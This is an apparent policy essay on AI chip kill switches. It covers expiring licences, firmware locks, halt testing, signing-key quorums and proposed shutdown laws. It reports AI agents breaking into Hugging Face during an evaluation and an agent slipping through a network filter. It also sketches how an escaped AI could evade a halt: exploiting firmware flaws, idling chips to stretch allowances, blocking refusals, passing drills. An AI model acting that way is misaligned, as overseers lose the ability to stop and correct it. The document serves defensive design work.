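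Nvidia's system also shows how expiring licences can cause accidents. *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes a fault in which a machine can't get a licence because its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them hasn't adjusted for daylight saving time. A similar fault in a worldwide licensing system could stop many lawful chips on the same night. The nonce method avoids this problem because the chip compares random numbers and counts its own work, so it doesn't need to know the time.

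Intel On Demand sells licences for extra processor functions, and a customer without a licence still has a working processor. An emergency lock could disable the whole chip, so buyers would probably accept it less readily and attackers would have more reason to break it.

### What could defeat a firmware lock

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a better guide to how owners respond to a restriction they don't want. In 2021, the company restricted mining on some of its gaming GPUs, which miners had been buying in large numbers. Users overcame the restriction. They had physical possession of the hardware and could earn more money by removing the limit. The owner of a cluster of unlicensed AI chips would be in the same position, with far more money at stake.

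Petrie expected licensing firmware to be simpler than the mining limiter, because a licence check only has to count, while the limiter had to detect mining and leave games alone. Simpler code usually has fewer flaws, but Petrie also explains that even one could be serious. If the manufacturer signs a version with a flaw that defeats the licence check, any chip that can run that version can stay unlocked indefinitely, because rollback protection doesn't make the owner install a newer one. The authorizer can't force an update by withholding licences, since the chip no longer needs them.

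The manufacturer's signing key is another weak point. A thief or a dishonest employee could use it to sign firmware that has no licence check. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that no single stolen key would be enough to issue one. In a firmware-based system, this protects only the licences, because the manufacturer, or anyone else who controls its key, could still replace the firmware that checks them.

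Physical attacks are the main worry for export control, because smugglers have the chips and can take their time. Petrie accepts that the system remains open to such attacks without new hardware, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also presents firmware locks as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. A lock that disabled nine out of ten smuggled chips would be a great success by that standard.

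An emergency halt has to meet a different standard because the attacker may be the AI system it is meant to stop. An AI system running on somebody else's servers can't open up a chip without human help, but it can look for flaws in the firmware, and a single flaw might unlock every chip of the same model at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already good at finding weaknesses in software. If such a system found a flaw before the authorizer acted, the halt might stop only the chips the system wasn't using.

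A firmware lock could still help in a less extreme case, such as a company that refused to shut down a dangerous model but could not break the lock in time. It could also be ready years before anything stronger. By 2025, though, Petrie had concluded that attackers could exploit single points of failure in a firmware lock, and proposed building the check into thousands of separate circuits on each chip. Each circuit would need its own licence, and without one it would block a function that the chip needs.

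## Setting how fast the halt takes effect, and testing it

A chip can keep running after a halt for at most the length of its operating licence. The same limit applies to a lawful chip that loses contact with the authorizer by accident, because in both cases the chip just stops receiving renewals. A faster halt therefore requires either a shorter licence, which leaves less time to restore a lost connection, or another way to signal to the chip that a halt has been ordered.

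### How quickly licences run out

Suppose that every licence lasts for a time T, that each chip renews only when its licence expires, and that renewals are spread evenly over time. When the authorizer stops issuing licences, the time left on existing licences is spread evenly between zero and T. After a time t, every chip that had less than t left has stopped. Those chips make up a share t/T of the total, so the share still running is 1 − t/T. The last chip stops at time T, and the average chip runs for half of T.

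| Time since renewals stopped | Still running, 12-hour licences | Still running, 7-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 99.4% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 96.4% |
| 12 hours | 0% | 92.9% |
| 1 day | 0% | 85.7% |
| 3.5 days | 0% | 50% |
| 7 days | 0% | 0% |

Both licence lengths are realistic. Petrie's 2025 paper assumes two licences a day in one calculation, but its discussion of network failures suggests licences that last for days.

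Neither 12-hour nor 7-day licences would stop chips quickly compared with how fast an AI system can act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. If the authorizer had stopped renewals when the attack began, 12-hour licences would have run out at about the time the agents gained that access, and with 7-day licences 92% of the chips would still have been running. Copying a 500 GB model over a one-gigabit connection takes 67 minutes, and in that time even 12-hour licences would have stopped only 9% of the chips. Expiring licences therefore limit how long an escaped system can use the chips, but probably won't stop it from copying itself elsewhere first.

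The table also applies to accidents. If the authorizer's service fails for an hour, 8.3% of chips with 12-hour licences stop. In a training cluster of 100,000 chips, about 8,300 stop, which halts the whole run.

To avoid this, chips would renew early. Suppose a chip tops up its allowance to 12 hours once an hour. It then always has at least 11 hours left, so lawful users can keep running through any outage shorter than that. Early renewal also delays a deliberate halt. Some chips would otherwise stop soon after the halt began, but with early renewal none stop for the first 11 hours, and then they all stop during the twelfth.

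How long a reserve chips need depends on how long failures last. Ordinary faults at a well-run company are short. A faulty code change at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT's search feature for about 35 minutes in July 2025, and a scheduling fault there disrupted several models for about 30 minutes in March 2026. A two-hour reserve would have covered both. The authorizer also has to plan for rarer failures that could last for days, such as a storm that cuts a data centre's cables or an attack on the authorizer itself.

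A backup connection seems a better answer to long outages than a long licence. In Petrie's 2025 design, every circuit on a chip sends its own nonce, and Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send about 10 kB of nonces to renew. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 GB, which a satellite link of 10 megabits per second could send in about 13 minutes. The replies might be four times as large, because a standard signature is longer than a nonce, but the link could still deliver them in about an hour. A large data centre with such a link could manage with 12-hour licences even if its main connection were down for a week. The backup link would not help if the authorizer's service failed, so the authorizer would also need several sites that could each issue licences.

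### What the chip counts

The calculation so far assumes that a licence runs down with time. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip instead subtracts one from its allowance for each operation it performs. An idle chip therefore keeps its allowance as long as it has power.

An AI system could delay the halt by running its chips only occasionally. Suppose it controls seven chips, enough for one copy of a trillion-parameter model, and each has a full 12-hour allowance. If it runs the model for one minute in every hour, the allowance lasts 30 days. The system would get very little done in that time, but it could wait until people had stopped looking for it.

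*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the limit in FLOPs (individual arithmetic calculations). That suits its aim of restricting large training runs, but it makes the halt slower for a model in use. When a chip answers requests a few at a time, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory and performs far fewer calculations per second than it does in training. A quota meant to last 12 hours in training would last five days if the running model performed a tenth as many calculations per second.

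Clock cycles, which Petrie chose in 2024, track elapsed time more closely because the clock keeps running while the chip waits for work. But chips commonly slow their clocks when idle to save power, and this would make the licence last longer too.

For an emergency halt, the chip should count elapsed time, which it can do without knowing the date. It could start a timer when it accepts a licence and stop working when the timer reaches the limit. It wouldn't need a battery to keep the timer running while the power is off, because in Petrie's 2025 design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An attacker might try to slow the timer, so the chip could compare several internal clocks to detect tampering, as Petrie suggested.

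### Stops that work within seconds

Companies can stop their own models much faster than any of these licences would. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the wider set of safeguards that includes this system.

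凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a problem serious enough to stop the job, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software uses a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, to avoid checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants the stop to be immediate.

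In effect, this is an expiring licence that lasts about 35 seconds. It also fails like one, because the software refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. OpenAI can use such a short licence because the jobs and the system that authorizes them are in the same company's infrastructure. If a worldwide authorizer used a licence this short, a one-minute outage would stop every chip it covered.

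The system also covers less than a chip lock. It applies to OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have their own shutdown procedures. The software that runs the model enforces the refusal, so an AI system that took over that software might be able to ignore the refusal.

A fast switch is useful only if a person or an automatic system triggers it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September, several weeks before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent in training found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff had to end it manually about two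 and a half hours after the alert.

Detection and the first human response took 15 minutes in total. Nearly all of the delay came afterwards, while the company knew about the problem but the model was still running. The whole response was still faster than waiting for licences to expire would have been. Two and a half hours after renewals stopped, 79% of chips with 12-hour licences would still be running, even if none had renewed early.

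### Combining a fast command with a slow expiry

An authorizer could get most of the speed of a command without giving up the protection of an expiring licence. One way would be to have chips contact it often but give them a long reserve. For example, each chip could ask for a renewal every hour and hold a 12-hour allowance. The authorizer would have three possible responses:

- It sends a licence, and the chip tops up its allowance.
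- It sends nothing, because its service or the network has failed. The chip keeps running on its reserve and tries again.
- It sends a signed refusal, and the chip sets its allowance to zero.

The refusal distinguishes a halt from an outage. Every chip that receives one stops within an hour of the order, and after 30 minutes on average. If somebody blocks the refusal, the chip stops when its reserve runs out, at most 12 hours later. The refusal would contain the nonce from the chip's request, so an attacker couldn't save the refusal and reuse it to stop the chip another day. To stop chips faster, the authorizer could also send a command to every chip within reach without waiting for the next request.

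Suppose the refusal reaches 95% of 5 million chips. The other 250,000 would keep running for at least 11 hours, because each had topped up its allowance in the hour before the halt. An AI system would block the refusal for exactly the chips it was using, so the missed 5% would not be random and might include all the ones that mattered. The authorizer should choose the length of the reserve as if no command will reach the dangerous system, and treat any faster stop as a bonus.

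The refusal is a kind of shutdown command, so a stolen key becomes more dangerous again. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on which emergency the authorizer expects. A refusal within an hour would be very useful against a company that won't shut down its model but doesn't interfere with its network, though it would probably make no difference against an AI system that already controls the servers.

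### Testing the stop before an emergency

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. Both have to work the first time they are needed, after years of doing nothing. Engineers at these plants measure a shutdown system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses this measure for systems that have to act less than about once a year.

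For a simple system, a good approximation is:

probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate counts only hidden faults that would prevent a shutdown. Just after a successful test, the chance that the system has such a fault is zero. It then rises almost steadily until the next test, when it equals the failure rate times the test interval. An emergency could come at any time between tests, so on average the chance is half that.

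A shutdown mechanism that develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average has a failure rate of 0.1 per year. If its operators test it once a year, the probability of failure on demand is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, or 1 in 20. If they test it every month, the probability falls to about 0.004, or 1 in 240. IEC 61508 has four levels of reliability for such systems, each ten times stricter than the one below. Yearly tests would put this mechanism in the lowest level and monthly tests in the second lowest.

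A 1 in 240 chance of failure would have different effects depending on where the fault is. If the fault is in something all chips share, such as the authorizer's signing equipment, there is a 1 in 240 chance that the whole halt fails. If each chip's lock can fail independently, every halt would stop most chips but miss about 1 in 240. Out of 5 million chips, about 21,000 would keep running, enough to run almost 3,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

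With expiring licences, even millions of successful renewals are no evidence that the halt works. A chip that has lost the ability to stop still renews its licence and works normally, so nobody notices the fault, whereas a chip that can't renew stops and its owner complains. Testing the halt therefore requires letting licences run out on purpose.

The operator can run a simple partial test of the lock every time a chip restarts, at least in Petrie's 2025 design, where the allowance starts at zero. If the chip completes a small calculation before the operator loads a licence, the lock is broken. This test wouldn't show whether the allowance runs down correctly during normal use, so some chips would also need to run until their licences expired.

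Full drills that idled every chip for one hour a month would take up only 0.14% of the world's AI computing capacity. Interrupting training runs would add to the disruption, but operators could schedule most drills during maintenance or between runs.

The authorizer could also test the locks by withholding licences from a random sample of chips. If it samples 3,000 chips and all of them stop, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 locks in the fleet are broken. It would need a new sample after each firmware update, because an update could introduce the same fault into every chip.

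A drill on a few chips could stop many more. OpenAI's fault in July 2025 shows how this can happen. The faulty change went to a control cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran some of OpenAI's public services. A drill order should list each chip it applies to, and the operator should check beforehand what those chips are doing.

A good drill would test people as well as chips. In the September incident, the clearest example of a failure on demand at an AI company, an automatic stop didn't work and a manual one took hours. Some drills should begin with an unannounced alert, so that staff have to decide whether to stop a job and then carry out that decision. Governments have begun to ask for tests too. Stan reports that California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September that calls for work on a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular checks that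 it works.

None of this measures how well the halt would work against an AI system that is trying to defeat it. The formula treats faults as accidents that happen at a steady rate. A system that had found a way around the lock could let every drill succeed and bypass the lock only in a real halt. Testing for that means paying people, and probably using other AI systems, to attack the lock.

### Checking that the chips have stopped

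After ordering a halt, the authorizer would need to know whether it had worked. Feldgoise and colleagues include this among the questions officials should answer before issuing a shutdown order. Evidence could come from the chips, electricity meters and people on site.

A chip could send a signed report of its state, like those Petrie suggested in 2024 to prevent hoarding. In that design, a chip that has run out of licences sends a message asking for more. If the chip signed this message and included a fresh number from the authorizer, the message would be good evidence that the chip had stopped.

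The main circuit in Petrie's 2025 design can't sign a report by itself, because it stores only the authorizer's public key and holds no secret, which also leaves nothing for an attacker to steal. Petrie suggests as future work that the circuits could keep a signed record of the computations they allow. They would then need secrets of their own, which attackers might try to extract.

An AI system that was hiding chips from the authorizer would not pass on their reports, so reports are least useful for the chips that matter most. A silent chip might be off, broken or still working. But if its lock works and its licence counts elapsed time, the authorizer knows it has stopped once the longest licence has run out. This is an advantage of expiring licences over commands, because a chip that stays silent after a command might still be working, however long the authorizer waits.

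Electricity use is harder to fake. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts at full load, and a halt would cause a large and sudden drop. The power company's meter, which would be difficult for an AI system inside the building to alter, could show that most of the chips had stopped, provided the site wasn't running on its backup generators. But one server with eight working chips adds only 5.6 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the original load, which would be hard to distinguish from the power used by fans and idling machines. To find the last few servers, people would need to read the meters on individual racks, and they should do so in person if the AI system might control the building's software.

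Inspectors could also visit unannounced, as Petrie recommended in 2024, to look for tampering and to check that chips are where their owners say they are. If 1 in 1,000 chips is still running, inspectors who check 3,000 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a single running server among 5 million chips, so inspectors would need other clues, such as unusual network traffic.

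### Starting again

Restarting may take longer than stopping. Every halted chip has an allowance of zero, so they all need new licences at once.

Petrie (2025) assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 licence-checking circuits, and two licences a day for every circuit. The authorizer would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. After a complete halt, all 1 billion circuits would be waiting for a licence. If the authorizer could sign at twice the normal rate, it would clear the queue in six hours.

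Longer licences would slow the restart further if the authorizer bought only enough equipment for normal demand. With 7-day licences, it would need to sign far fewer per second in normal times, and at twice that rate the restart would take three and a half days. The authorizer should therefore choose its equipment for the restart and accept that most of it will be idle the rest of the time.

It would be better for the authorizer to license one cluster at a time, because a training run can't resume until it has all the chips it needs. If the authorizer answered requests in random order, a cluster of 100,000 chips would wait until almost the end of the six hours.

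A sudden rush can also cause new failures. In March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which temporarily reduced the company's capacity to run its models. Releasing chips in stages would reduce this risk.

Staging doesn't prevent renewals from coming in waves. If the authorizer gives every chip a 12-hour licence within the same hour, all those licences will expire within the same hour too, and a short outage during a wave of renewals could stop nearly every chip that had no reserve. The authorizer could prevent this by giving the first licences random lengths between one and 12 hours.

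Once the chips have licences, engineers can resume training runs from saved states. Developers regularly save a model's weights and the other data they need to continue, so in a halt they lose only the work done since the last save. If they save every 30 minutes, they lose 15 minutes of work on average. For 100,000 chips, that is 25,000 chip-hours, which is expensive but not ruinous. Most of the cost of a halt would come from the time the chips were off.

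The greater risk is that the dangerous job resumes too. Software for managing large clusters often restarts interrupted jobs automatically, and it can't distinguish halted jobs from crashed ones. Operators would need to turn this feature off before loading any licences, then approve jobs one by one. If an AI system had access to the saved states, operators might have to restore a copy from before the incident and lose days or weeks of work. Some jobs shouldn't resume at all. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would not continue training the model involved.

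## Deciding who can order the halt and who holds the keys

Someone has to decide that an emergency justifies stopping chips, and someone, not necessarily the same person, has to control the signing keys used to carry out that decision. A law could give the decision to a minister and the keys to engineers who must obey, or it could let the key holders decide for themselves by signing or refusing to sign. As of December 2026, nobody has either job for AI chips. The American proposals of 2026 deal only with the decision. They would let an official order a company to shut down its AI model using the company's own controls.

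### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) sets out such a power in detail. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. The power applies once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means any of these:

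- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

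Only the clause on deaths and damage requires any harm, so the Secretary could act under the others before harm occurs. The clause on unintended goals is broad enough that it would probably cover an agent that loosened its own permissions to finish a task sooner. The main restraint is that the response must be proportionate. The Secretary would still have to wait for an incident, so even strong evidence that a model was likely to escape next week would not be enough.

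It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's evaluations. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running. Lieu's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably hadn't considered a case like this.

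Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. An order could use any measure that fits the incident.

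After receiving an order, the company must save the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an inspection or a forensic review. Saving the weights helps investigators work out what went wrong, but leaves the company able to restart the model.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the petition is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the Secretary had to reconsider it. This seems right for an emergency, because an appeal that suspended the order would give an escaped system days to copy itself. But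 the bill sets no expiry date for orders, and they would be harder to abuse if they expired after a week or two unless the Secretary renewed them.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, which it could afford for quite a while.

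The Secretary can impose fines only after notice and a hearing. If a company refused to obey, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to take it to court, but nobody in government would have a switch of their own. As the German broadcaster DW pointed out, the measure would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. The main thing a chip lock would add is a switch the government could use without that cooperation.

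The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress needed to get it "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who escapes the bill

The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that includes one, and offers the system to others through something like an online service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. CISA would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so these thresholds could change.

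Nvidia would not meet the conditions by selling chips, nor would a data-centre owner by renting out servers. Nobody would have to build a lock into a chip, and nobody could order a chipmaker to disable its chips. A cloud company that sells access to a large model might qualify because of that service, but the order would apply to the model, not the hardware.

The hacking example from Colgan and colleagues shows a gap in the bill. A mid-sized firm runs its adapted model on leased servers and probably earns too little for the bill to apply to it. The original developer may earn enough, but doesn't control the firm's copy. The cloud company could switch the servers off, but the Secretary couldn't order it to do so.

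Read literally, the bill might also not cover a model when it is newest and least understood. A model still in research has no customers, and a model released in March earned nothing in the previous calendar year. Whether such models are covered depends largely on whether "technology" means one model or a company's whole series of models. This matters in practice because one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

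A law for chip halts would have to designate an authorizer and require manufacturers to build the lock into their chips. It would also have to let the authorizer stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong, since an escaped model could be running on anybody's hardware. That is a much larger power than ordering a developer to stop its own product, so Congress would presumably want stronger safeguards than a petition to the official who gave the order.

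### Other shutdown powers in 2026

The United States came closest to ordering a shutdown in June 2026, using a trade law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* recounts that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic, the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic put the models back online.

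The government got a much wider shutdown than it had ordered because the only law available was one about foreigners. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) calls this use of export law awkward and presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to both it and the Hugging Face break-in. I'm less sure that the bill fits the June case.

The researchers had found a weakness, but no public account describes the models pursuing goals of their own or causing $100 million in damage, so there was arguably no covered incident.

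California is considering a shutoff power of its own. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived a kill-switch idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It did not require a shutoff but asked experts to consider one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days later, Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich to the panel (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Three of them had worked on technology policy for the federal government, and Hadfield studies AI regulation.

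The recommendations, published on 18 November, include authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Companies would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A shutdown power has political support in California but is not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly.

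The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. This could matter as much as the shutdown power, because an official can't order a halt over an incident that nobody has reported. H.R. 9917 would allow 15 days, far longer than the break-in at Hugging Face took.

The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale reported in September (*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

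### Storing and splitting the signing key

With a chip lock, whoever controls the signing key can stop chips or keep them running, even without legal authority. Petrie recommends keeping such keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that create a key internally and use it to sign messages. The key never leaves the device in readable form, and many models erase it if somebody opens the case, so an employee with access to an HSM can't copy the key. That employee could still use the HSM to sign something improper, which is another reason to require a quorum of several independent signers for each licence.

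The simplest kind of quorum gives each holder a separate key. The chip stores all the matching public keys and accepts a licence only if it carries enough valid signatures. This scheme is easy to understand and check, but the chip has to verify several signatures for every licence.

Another method splits one key into shares. For a quorum of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. A quorum of three uses a parabola, and a quorum of k uses a curve that k points determine. The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, but the idea is the same. The weakness is that the complete key exists in one place whenever the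 holders combine their shares.

Threshold signing removes this weakness. Each holder's computer uses its share of the key to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key. The chip needs only one public key and has to check only one signature, which suits the small circuits in Petrie's 2025 design.

Splitting the key would also make it easier to replace a holder. Petrie would hardwire the authorizer's public number into the chip, so if each holder had a separate key, the authorizer could never remove a holder from chips already made, even if that holder's government fell or left the agreement. With a split key, the holders can issue new shares of the same key to a new group. The old shares would still work together, though, so the authorizer would have to trust that enough former holders had destroyed theirs.

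People could not approve thousands of licences a second, so each key holder would run servers that signed automatically until somebody told them to stop. Refusing would then take a deliberate decision, just as ordering a shutdown does. The servers could instead stop signing unless a person reconfirmed every day, but then accidentally missing a confirmation would count as a refusal.

### Lessons from the internet's root key

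Since 2010, the internet's naming system has relied on a key under shared control to authenticate the root zone, the top level of the directory of website names. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in HSMs at two guarded sites in Virginia and California. Four times a year, staff and trusted volunteers from several countries hold a ceremony at one of the sites to use the key. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and at least three must normally take part to activate an HSM. Another seven volunteers help protect the backup, and restoring the key would take five of them. ICANN follows a published script and streams the ceremonies online.

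At each ceremony, the root key signs a working key's credentials for the next few months, and the working key does the everyday signing. A chip authorizer could try the same arrangement to avoid gathering people for every licence. But a chip that can't check the date couldn't distinguish an expired working key from a current one, so anyone who copied a working key might be able to use it indefinitely. Threshold signing by automatic servers seems safer for such chips.

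ICANN's problems have mostly been practical. In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, which delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic made travel difficult, so officers sent ICANN staff the keys to their deposit boxes, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. Websites kept working because ICANN signs well in advance. A chip authorizer could also issue licences months ahead, but then a halt would take months to take effect because the chips could run until those licences expired.

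The internet's root key ceremonies show that people from different countries can guard a key together for 16 years, but not whether they could agree within an hour to stop a large part of the world's AI chips. The crypto officers at these ceremonies check that everybody follows the procedure. Whether to issue the next three months of signatures isn't their decision, and nobody wants them to refuse.

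### How many holders have to agree

Suppose a licence needs signatures from k of n key holders. The chips can't get a licence if fewer than k holders are willing to sign, so n − k + 1 refusals halt them, whereas a shutdown command under the same rule needs k holders to consent.

Raising the quorum, the number of key holders who must sign a licence or a shutdown command, makes it easier to stop chips by withholding licences and harder to stop them with a command. With five holders and a quorum of three, either method takes three holders. With a quorum of five, a single holder can halt the chips by refusing to sign a licence, but a shutdown command needs all five.

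It also makes accidents more likely. Suppose that each holder is unavailable 1% of the time, and that these failures are independent. A 5-of-5 scheme works only if all five are available, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or about once in 20 tries. A 3-of-5 scheme fails only if at least three holders are unavailable together:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

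That is about once in 100,000 tries. Over a year, the 5-of-5 scheme would be unable to issue licences for about 18 days in total, and the 3-of-5 scheme for about five minutes.

Holders can also misjudge an emergency. In the table, each of five holders has an 80% chance of refusing licences in time when the danger is real, and a 5% chance of refusing them when the alarm is false. These percentages are only for illustration.

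| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that halt the chips | Chance that outages block a licence | Chance of a halt in a real emergency | Chance of a halt in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 in 20 million | 74% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 94% | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 1 in 44 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 99.97% | 1 in 4 |

If each of the five key holders independently had an 80% chance of agreeing in a real emergency, a shutdown command that needed all five would go out only 33% of the time. Using one mechanism's quorum for the other could therefore be a serious mistake.

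A 3-of-5 scheme looks like a reasonable starting point for licences. It tolerates two missing holders, and no two holders can stop the chips by themselves. The real figures would be worse than the table's because holders share weaknesses. If all five used the same HSM software and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing everywhere at once, the scheme would fail about once in 990 tries instead of once in 100,000. In an emergency, the holders would also see much the same evidence and talk to each other, so they might all make the same mistake.

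An authorizer that used both expiring licences and signed refusals could set a different quorum for each. For example, three of five key holders could stop renewals, which would halt chips as their 12-hour reserves ran out, while a signed refusal, which would halt them immediately, would need four. A bare majority could then stop the chips, but the other holders would have several hours to persuade the majority to resume renewals.

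### Lessons from the locks on nuclear weapons

Since the early 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. It first did so because it kept weapons in allied countries and worried that somebody might use them without permission. The locks resemble operating licences, since the person holding the device can't use it until a distant authority provides something secret.

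Military commanders had reason to dislike the locks on nuclear weapons, because a lock that won't open in a war makes the weapon useless. For decades the Navy's submarine missiles had none, partly because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so the codes wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Key holders for AI chips would face similar pressure from owners who wanted reliable service, and could make the lock almost useless by issuing licences that lasted for months.

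The comparison with nuclear weapon locks fails because a licensed chip needs approval every day or so, while a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life without anyone noticing. The weapons also belong to the government that controls the codes, whereas private companies in many countries own the chips. And the president alone can order a missile launch, although two officers must act together to carry it out. Nuclear locks therefore enforce one person's authority, much as a chip lock would if the Secretary of Homeland Security could order every key holder to stop signing.

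### Who should hold the keys

A chip's manufacturer could act fastest, because it knows its products and already signs their firmware. But its revenue comes from the customers whose chips it would have to disable, so it might hesitate in an emergency. At other times it could misuse the power for commercial advantage, for example by delaying licences for a customer who had bought a rival's chips.

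A national regulator has less to gain commercially and could see secret intelligence about the threat. But it could use the keys for political ends, such as punishing a company that had criticised the government or pressuring another country in a trade dispute. The chips would outlast the government that set up the system, so people judging the arrangement should imagine the keys in the hands of an administration they distrust.

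Spreading the keys among several agencies would protect against a thief or a corrupt official, but not against a president who could give orders to all of them. A quorum limits political misuse only if enough holders can safely refuse. Within one country, the holders might include a judge, a legally independent technical body, and someone chosen by the opposition. Including the manufacturer might also help, as long as it couldn't block a halt by itself.

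Several states could hold the keys together. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible choices. If two rival states hold the keys and each licence needs both signatures, either state can switch off the other's chips. If one signature is enough, either state can keep every chip running, so a halt needs both to agree. Rivals would probably accept only the one-signature rule, especially since China already distrusts American control over its chips. Adding neutral holders would allow a 3-of-5 rule, but both rivals would have to trust that those holders were impartial.

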